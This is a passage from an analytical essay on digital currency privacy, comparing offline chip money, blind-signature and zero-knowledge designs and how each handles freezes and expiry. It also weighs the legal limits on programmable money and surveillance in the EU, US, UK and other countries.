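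kiffmeister (2026) reports in *Kiffmeister’s #Fintech Daily Digest (20261013)* that central banks can adjust the settings of the Aurum prototype to suit their own policies and appetite for risk. This makes it useful to many of them. But if officials can adjust how much privacy people get, the protection depends partly on who those officials are.

### Money in a locked chip

The offline digital euro would avoid most of this cryptography by keeping money in a secure chip in a phone or card. Users must prove their identity to load the chip, which they do over the internet. Two people can then pay each other by tapping their devices together, and the recipient can spend the money again without contacting a bank. The chips keep no trace of these payments, so both payer and payee would be hidden. The operator sees only how much people load and how much they later pay back into an account.

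Limits on holdings would be the main safeguard against crime. The ECB has discussed a limit of about €3,000 per person, covering online and offline holdings together. Businesses couldn't hold any digital euros, and it is unclear what that would mean for offline payments. A drug dealer could take payment offline but would soon reach the limit, and would have to prove their identity to move the money into a bank.

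The plan works only if the chip deletes money as it pays it out and the owner can't interfere. If Ana broke open her chip and copied €50, she could spend it at a hundred shops and take home €5,000 worth of goods. Each shop's device would accept the money, and nobody would detect the fraud until the shops went online. *Digital Euro* argues that owners will eventually succeed, because they have unlimited time alone with the device and a large reward for breaking it. It cites a long series of successful attacks on chips that their makers had called secure.

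It also cites the CAP theorem, a mathematical result which here means that a payment system can't both accept payments while devices are disconnected and guarantee that nobody spends the same money twice. A forger who has broken one chip can copy money at almost no cost, without having to print and distribute every note as a banknote forger does. The ECB could block the affected type of device, but the block would reach each shop's device only when that device came back online. The ECB has said that a bank, a merchant or sometimes a consumer would bear the losses, and it has not included itself.

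Money on chips has worked before in a more limited form. Senn and colleagues note that Austria's Quick cards and Germany's Geldkarte stored money on a chip in the 1990s, but people could spend it only at shop terminals and couldn't pass it from card to card. A low ceiling would also limit what a forger could spend in any one payment. The scheme is riskier than the word "secure" suggests, but it may be acceptable for small sums if somebody agrees in advance to cover the losses.

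### Rules about people and rules about coins

A payment system that hides the payer can still be programmable. Rules that name a person need that person's identity, but many other rules need only a date or the payee's line of business, and the operator of a system like Tourbillon has both.

The denomination keys make such rules simple to add. The bank already signs coins worth 4 with one key and coins worth 8 with another. It could create a third key for coins that expire on 30 June, and a fourth for coins that it will redeem only for grocers. These food coins would still be programmable money, but a benefits office could pay claimants in them without finding out which grocer each claimant used.

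GNU Taler already has both kinds of feature. Its coins expire, although a wallet that goes online in time automatically swaps them for new ones. A parent can also attach an age limit to a child's coins, which lets a shop check that the buyer is old enough without learning who the buyer is. Privacy and programmability are therefore separate properties, but they can still conflict in practice, as BIS found in Aurum, because a rule that depends on hidden information requires an extra proof.

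With a zero-knowledge design, a wallet that can prove its owner has spent less than 1,000 could also, with suitable changes, prove that its owner isn't on a list of banned people. The operator wouldn't learn who was paying, but a banned person's wallet couldn't produce the proof, so the payment would fail. Hiding the payer therefore stops rules aimed at named people only if the system doesn't also require payers to prove things about their identity.

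| | Freeze a named person | Bar a payee | Make all money expire | Refuse to issue new money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, or the online digital euro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blind-signature coins, including GNU Taler | Only the bank account, not coins already withdrawn | Yes | Yes | Yes, to one person or to everyone |
| Zero-knowledge accounts | No, unless payers must prove they are not on a list | No, if the design also hides the payee | Yes | Yes |
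| Offline money in chips | No, unless devices check for blocked wallets | Only when the payee pays the money into a bank | Yes, if the chips can enforce a date | Yes |
| Banknotes | No | No | Yes, by withdrawing the notes | Yes |

The last two columns are almost the same in every row, and banknotes do no better than the rest. Nigeria's central bank cancelled its old notes without knowing who held them, though the backlash showed the risk of a measure that affects everyone at once. The first column matters more if the concern is coercion tailored to each person, and in that column the private designs differ from an ordinary account.

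The remaining gap is that the operator can refuse new coins to one person. It can't follow people once they have withdrawn their money, but it knows who is asking for more. A person refused new coins would have only days to find another way to live if they live from payday to payday, but about a month if they keep a month's spending in coins. A month could be long enough for a court to step in or for the person to leave the country.

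### What police would lose

Privacy for payers would help some criminals. Visible income makes it harder to sell drugs or collect ransoms, because the recipients have to bring the money to a bank. It does much less against crimes where police need to catch the payer, such as paying for images of child abuse or sending money to a terrorist group. Police who arrested the seller could see the seller's income but couldn't get a list of customers from the payment system.

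Investigators would also lose the links between accounts. In BIS's Project Hertha, the payment system didn't need names, but it had a code for the payer and the payee of every payment. With Chaum's coins, the system would have no code for the payer, so *Digital Euro*'s suggestion that police would do equally well is hard to believe. People who trusted one another could also share coins by copying the files, and the operator wouldn't notice unless two of them spent the same coin.

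How much this matters depends on the sums involved. Cash already gives criminals the same protection, and societies accept that for everyday amounts. Anonymous coins would be more useful to criminals than cash for paying someone a thousand miles away. A withdrawal limit of a few hundred euros a week would keep most people's shopping private and make a large bribe very slow to assemble. It would also reduce how much a targeted person could put aside before their account was frozen.

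### Cameras, phones and loyalty cards

Another objection is that hiding the payer is pointless when so much other information identifies them. BIS acknowledges that a loyalty card or a shop's facial recognition can connect a customer to a payment. The phone that sends the coins has a network address, so Senn and colleagues insist that a private system must also hide who is communicating with whom. A bank and a central bank working together could compare the times and amounts of withdrawals and deposits. If someone withdraws 137 at 10:02 and a shop deposits 137 at 10:04, they could easily guess the match. Even payment records without names can identify people once an observer knows a few of their purchases.

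These leaks weaken the protection but don't make it worthless, because the data is spread across thousands of shops and phone companies, whereas a ledger puts everything in one place. A government might be able to find out who had bought a particular book, but it would need to get the shop's video before the shop deleted it, then do the same for the next shop. AI greatly reduces that work, but the video still only gives the government a record of past purchases and doesn't let it block a payment.

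The company that makes a phone's operating system could disable the wallet app for one named person, much as American companies closed Judge Hohler's accounts. A wallet on a separate card would be safer in this respect than one that depends on a phone.

### When the operator changes the software

The most serious objection is that whoever runs the system can change its rules. A central bank that issues anonymous coins this year could require a name with every payment next year. It could announce that the anonymous coins will expire in June, and people would have to accept the new ones or lose their money.

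The central bank could also use a less visible method, secretly signing one person's withdrawals with a special key. The signature would mark that person's coins wherever they went, and the bank could then refuse them. Blinding doesn't prevent this, but a wallet needs the matching public key to blind a coin, so it can compare that key with the ones other people's wallets have received. This defence works only if independent people write or inspect the wallets, because if the bank supplies the only permitted app, the bank can leave out the check.

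The blinding takes place on users' own phones, so they don't have to trust the bank to do it. The bank can't expose the next payer by changing only its own computers. It must also get a new wallet onto millions of phones, where outsiders can examine it, or stop accepting the old wallets, which everyone would notice. No cryptographic method can stop a government from doing this openly, but blinding on the phone makes it hard for a handful of officials to do it quietly, as five officials did with the health codes in Henan.

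Blind signatures also protect past purchases. If a new government abolished anonymous coins, it still couldn't work out who had bought what in earlier years, because the bank's records never contained that information. BIS's second prototype protects past purchases less well, since someone could store its encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer. The digital yuan protects them even less, because its two data centres already hold the payments and the identities, and a change in the rules for combining them would expose payments as far back as the records go.

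## Laws that limit programmable money, and whether they would hold

No wallet design can stop a legislature from openly requiring names on payments, so premise 5 also depends on the law. The European Union plans to forbid programmable digital euros, and the United States has forbidden its agencies to issue a central bank digital currency. Britain has promised legislation, and several countries guarantee cash. A later government could undo any of these limits, but that might take anywhere from a day to several years, and much of their value comes from that delay.

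### What the digital euro law would forbid

Article 24 of the European Commission's draft law, which EU Monitor reproduces, states that "the digital euro shall not be programmable money." But the draft allows conditional payments, which run automatically "upon fulfilment of pre-defined conditions agreed by the payer and by the payee". For example, a shopper could arrange for an online shop to be paid when the parcel arrives. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote, kept this exception in its working text.

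The draft digital euro law would ban programmable money, which it defines as units that are not fully interchangeable. This would rule out euros that can be spent only on food. It would not stop the operator from blocking a named person's payments, because the euros in that person's wallet would still be the same as everyone else's. The ban therefore covers rules about goods, which are hard to enforce anyway, and leaves rules about people to data protection and human rights law. Some rules about people are necessary, since banks have to be able to freeze a fraudster's account. According to the European Parliament's summary, the law would also let the ECB restrict how visitors and former residents use the currency.

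The exception also has a gap. Suppose a benefits office pays a shop directly for up to €200 of a claimant's shopping, on condition that the basket contains only approved food. The office is the payer and the shop is the payee, and both have agreed to the condition. This seems to meet the definition of a conditional payment, yet the claimant has no more choice than with a food card. The definition doesn't require the consent of the person whose choices the condition limits, though a court might still object.

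### The word "never"

Panetta promised legislators that "the digital euro would never be programmable money", as Ledger Insights' *ECB’s Panetta says digital euro won’t be programmable, not a voucher* reported. The critical commentary *Digital Euro* objects that software is easy to modify and warns that public authorities can later allow what they now prohibit. They could even legalize the use of payment data for political persecution.

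The commentary also points out a change in the ECB's published answers. The ECB used to say that it "would not be able to" identify people from their payments. It now says that it "would not" identify them, which is a promise rather than a claim that it can't. It still says that it couldn't directly link payments to individuals.

A legal ban on programmable euros would be a stronger safeguard than a promise from the ECB, because the ECB couldn't repeal it. Under the procedure set out in the European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of the digital euro* (2026), officials who wanted expiring euros would need the Commission to propose a change and the Parliament and national governments to agree to it. The Commission proposed the digital euro law in June 2023, and legislators were still debating it in November 2026. Repealing the ban could take just as long, though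 it might be faster in a crisis. The EU's law on COVID-19 certificates took only three months in 2021.

The wording of some protections gives the ECB discretion. In the European Parliament's version, the ECB's detailed rules "shall" follow the principle of collecting as little data as possible but only "should" use privacy-enhancing technologies. Payment firms must ensure that nobody "unlawfully" passes users' data to foreign authorities, so a new law permitting such transfers would remove that protection.

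Meanwhile the ECB is building the system, which it estimates will cost €1.3 billion in total to develop. According to the commentary, spending so much before the ECB has a legal mandate presents legislators with a fait accompli. The ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published on 2 December, is subtitled "From vision to readiness". The ECB says it will adapt the design to the final law, and it could hardly be ready by 2029 if it waited. But legislators may find it harder to demand a different kind of ledger once engineers have built this one.

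### Fourteen hours of talks about sanctions

The EU's national governments agreed on their position on the digital euro law on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Governments Agree on Digital Euro in Key Step for Project* (2025). The European Parliament's economic committee backed the law by 43 votes to 14 on 23 June 2026, according to its press release *Digital Euro*. Three right-wing groups challenged the decision to open talks with the governments, but the full Parliament overruled them on 9 July by 416 votes to 169, with 22 abstentions, according to a later release also titled *Digital Euro*.

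*Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026) reported that talks were due to begin four days later. On 19 November the talks stopped at 4:30 in the morning, after more than 14 hours, without a deal. Coinlabs reports that the negotiators could not agree on whether people sanctioned only by a non-EU country should have access to the digital euro. One of the cases they discussed was the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court. They agreed to meet again.

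The committee's June agreement included rules to counter American sanctions, according to Sky TG24's *Euro digitale, dalle norme anti-Usa ai servizi base gratis* (2026). Pitz (2026), in *Das sind die strittigen Fragen beim Digitalen Euro*, explains that such sanctions are also one reason the EU wants its own payment system. A public currency can therefore protect people from exclusion as well as expose them to it. A law could give a sanctioned judge a right to a digital euro account that the judge could claim in court, whereas Visa has no duty to serve the judge. In February 2026 the Parliament declared equal access to payment services necessary for taking part in economic life, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament passed resolution on European Central Bank annual report 2025* (2026).

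To make the right work in practice, the law might have to require a post office or another public body to serve anyone the banks turn away. Banks would run the digital euro accounts, and European banks have refused the judges' payments for fear of American penalties. According to the commentary, the ECB's tender requires the standard app only for Apple and Android phones, so American companies could still obstruct people's use of it. The right would also protect people in Europe much less from the EU than from the United States, because it would do nothing for those on the EU's own sanctions list.

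### The American ban

On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies not to establish, issue or promote a central bank digital currency, and to stop any work on one. The order's stated reasons are threats to privacy, financial stability and American sovereignty. It is the broadest of these limits and the easiest to remove, because the next president could revoke it on the first day in office. Trump's order itself revoked one that President Biden had signed less than three years earlier, which encouraged research on a digital dollar.

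Congress could make the ban more durable. The House of Representatives voted for a permanent ban in July 2025, by 219 votes to 210. In March 2026, the Senate passed a housing bill that included a ban, but it would expire at the end of 2030.

The usual objection to the US executive order against central bank digital currencies is that it does not restrict private payment systems. American banks can still freeze deposits, and card networks can still drop customers. The order also promotes dollar stablecoins, and the GENIUS Act will soon require their issuers to be able to freeze tokens. The order's definition of a central bank digital currency covers only money that is a direct liability of the central bank. China's digital yuan has been a debt of commercial banks since January 2026, so an American copy would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the Federal Reserve ran the ledger.

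The order also bars the Federal Reserve from issuing a coin that hides the payer. The House bill exempts a digital dollar that is as private as cash, so it better fits the concern about surveillance.

The ban still offers some protection, because the United States has no single ledger of everyone's retail payments and a future president who wanted one would have to build it. The ECB began its digital euro project in 2020 and hopes to issue the currency in 2029. An American president could revoke the order in a day but might leave office before a similar system was ready. This protection will last only as long as no private system grows large enough to serve the same purpose.

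### The British promise

The Bank of England and the Treasury received more than 50,000 responses when they consulted the public on a digital pound, many of which raised concerns about privacy and control. In January 2024 they promised not to launch it until Parliament had passed a new law guaranteeing users' privacy. Neither institution would see users' personal data or program the currency. Private firms could offer programmable features to users who agreed to them.

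The two institutions planned to finish their design work in 2026 before deciding whether to build the currency. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, questioned in 2025 whether Britain needed one.

Nobody can enforce this promise in court. The Conservative government that made it lost office six months later, and its successor continued the project but isn't bound by the promise. The promise does give Parliament a chance to write a ban into law before launch. But a British Parliament can't bind a later one, so a later Parliament could repeal the ban, and could do so quickly. The Coronavirus Act 2020, which is more than 300 pages long, became law six days after it was introduced.

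### A right to cash

Slovakia put a right to pay in cash into its constitution in 2023, though sellers can refuse cash on reasonable grounds. In March 2026 nearly three-quarters of Swiss voters approved a constitutional guarantee that the national bank will supply cash. That guarantee doesn't oblige shops to accept cash, so people could still be unable to use it to buy things such as train tickets.

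A constitution may offer little protection when one party can rewrite it, as in Hungary. In April 2025, the ruling party used its two-thirds majority to add a right to cash through the fifteenth amendment to a constitution that was only 13 years old. The same amendment gave the government grounds to ban Pride marches.

The EU is negotiating a law on cash alongside a law on the digital euro. According to the European Parliament (2026), the Parliament wants governments to monitor the availability of cash and keep it accessible, and it wants to stop businesses from banning cash. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the national governments also want a duty to accept cash, with some exceptions, and plans for when electronic payments fail. On 10 November the ECB's Piero Cipollone urged legislators to finish both laws by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro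 Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026).

A right to spend cash doesn't help people get cash if their accounts are frozen. Governments also limit the size of cash payments. From July 2027, businesses in the EU will be barred from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for a purchase, and Spain already sets the limit at €1,000. A government could keep a constitutional right to cash but gradually lower the limit until the right covered little more than groceries.

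### How long each limit would last

| Limit | Who could remove it | How fast | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on programmable digital euros, if it passes | Commission, Parliament and national governments together | Months in a crisis, otherwise years | Blocks on named people |
| US executive order | The president | One day | Deposits, cards and stablecoins |
| British promise | The government, or Parliament once it has passed a law | A day for the promise, about a week for a law | Everything until a law exists |
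| Constitutional right to cash | A large majority in parliament, or voters in a referendum | Varies widely | Frozen accounts and limits on cash payments |

A government that can suspend a legal limit may not need to repeal it. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states interfere with privacy when the law allows it and the measure is necessary and proportionate. According to the commentary, a central database of payments would not be proportionate. In a war or a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, states can suspend the right to privacy itself, although courts can still review whether the situation strictly requires it.

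Temporary emergency powers in the United States can last for decades. The sanctions on the international judges rest on a law that lets a president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and then block people's property without a court order. Each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

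### Courts that act in time

Courts have sometimes acted quickly enough to make a difference. A judge restricted access to the US Treasury's payment systems the day after states sued, and Nigeria's Supreme Court suspended the deadline for old banknotes two days before it would have passed. In both cases the plaintiffs knew beforehand what the government planned to do. But the Canadian protesters learned of the freezes when their cards stopped working, and the first ruling in their favour came almost two years after they had their money back.

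A law could make every block temporary. If a block on a named person lapsed after three days unless a judge confirmed it, the government would have to go to court. Currently, the blocked person has to do so, without access to their money. The law would also require the operator to tell the person that a payment failed because of a block, and who ordered it. Police would object that a suspect who knows about a block can move money elsewhere. This is a good reason to let police block first and explain within three days, but it doesn't justify leaving the block in place for months.

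According to the commentary, citizens probably could not enforce any limit against the ECB, which has a practically unlimited legal budget and could claim immunity. Its conclusion that people have no effective remedy goes too far, because the EU treaties make the ECB liable for damage it causes, and people can sue it in the EU's courts. Claimants rarely win such cases, though, and a privacy violation is hard to prove if the victim never finds out who looked at the records.

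### Several keys and open code

Legislators can also make a limit harder to break by requiring several independent bodies to approve any change. Suppose the payment software accepts a new rule only if enough of five key holders sign it. A leader who wants an abusive rule has a 30% chance of pressuring each holder into signing, and each holder has a 90% chance of signing a useful change in time. If they decide independently, the results are:

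| Signatures needed | Chance an abusive rule passes | Chance a useful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 30% | 90% |
| Three of five | 16% | 99% |
| Four of five | 3% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.2% | 59% |

Requiring four of the five key holders to approve a change looks best here, since it cuts the risk of abuse to a tenth without making useful changes any less likely. But if the same leader appoints all five holders, the chance of an abusive rule could return to 30% or higher. The euro area has an unusual advantage because national central banks in different countries could hold the keys, and no single government could give orders to all of them. An American or Chinese system would have to find independent holders within one country.

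Dividing the work among many firms also means a new rule takes longer to take effect, but the digital euro would divide only the customer accounts among them. A person refused by one bank could try another, whereas a rule on the central platform that settles online payments would apply everywhere at once.

Publishing the software would help outsiders notice a change. The commentary distinguishes between secret code, code that people can only read, and free software, which they can also modify and run themselves. The ECB has reserved the rights to its software and has not said how it will license the online version. Open code protects people most on their own phones, where an expert can check that the installed app matches the published version. It protects them less on the central platform, because the operator could publish one program and run another.

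Rules also depend on numerical thresholds, which officials can change without touching the rest of the law. Pitz reports that members of the European Parliament from several parties have proposed giving small digital euro payments more privacy than large ones. In *Central Bank Digital Cash*, Grigg (2022), who has designed digital cash systems since the 1990s, calls this kind of threshold a dial and argues that governments would promise a high limit at launch and lower it later. He compares an American proposal to report accounts with more than $600 a year in transactions with a Kenyan plan to report only single payments above $10,000. A threshold written into the law would be harder to lower than one left to the central bank.

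### Whether a state can commit to privacy

Grigg argues more broadly that central banks need to make a credible commitment to keep payments private, and that this will be very hard because one exception leads to another. He starts with a system in which nobody may see the records, and expects intelligence agencies to be the first to get access, by demanding it or stealing it. They would then pass what they learned to the police. Tax officials would ask courts and parliaments repeatedly until one agreed, and other departments would follow with good reasons of their own, such as finding parents who don't pay child support. Once enough officials had access, a private detective could bribe one of them.

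He calls the underlying problem a paradox. If people trust the money to be private, they use it more, so the records become more valuable and officials try harder to get them.

His best evidence comes from Chipper, a Dutch smart card he worked on in the late 1990s. Its security team believed payments were private, but the Dutch central bank had insisted on a secret database in case criminals broke the system. Only two managers could open it. Then customers began losing money when they pulled a card out of the reader too early. The managers looked up those payments to refund them, and when there were too many cases, they gave the support staff access. Most of the company still thought the system was private. This is one insider's recollection, but it is believable because nobody involved meant any harm.

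Grigg would make access without a specific court order a crime with a mandatory prison sentence, except for the intelligence agencies, which he thinks nobody can keep out. He admits that this leaves the help desk problem unsolved. The exception is also large, because a government that wanted to act against its opponents might well use those agencies.

One reply to these doubts is that they apply to every civil liberty. No parliament can guarantee that a later one will keep jury trials or free elections, yet both have lasted for centuries in some countries. People defend them, judges are used to enforcing them, and politicians who attack them lose support. Singapore offers a small example involving digital records. The government had said it would use COVID-19 contact-tracing data only for public health, and people were angry to learn in January 2021 that the police could use it too. Their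 anger led Parliament within weeks to limit police use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism, though not to ban it.

The reply works less well for payment records than for elections, because everyone notices a cancelled election, while an official can read someone's payments without that person noticing. Restoring a broken law also protects only future payments, since the official will still know about the old ones.

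Voting offers a closer comparison. Most democracies protect ballot secrecy by keeping voters' names off ballot papers, rather than by forbidding officials to look at them. Britain numbers its ballot papers, so officials could in principle trace a vote to the voter. They seal the papers after the count, open them only on a court's or Parliament's order, and destroy them after a year. Claims that the security services once traced Communist voters remain unproved. A legal limit on traceable records can evidently last a long time. But a payment ledger would cover every day rather than a single act every few years, and officials might keep it for much longer than a year, which would give them more time to break the limit.
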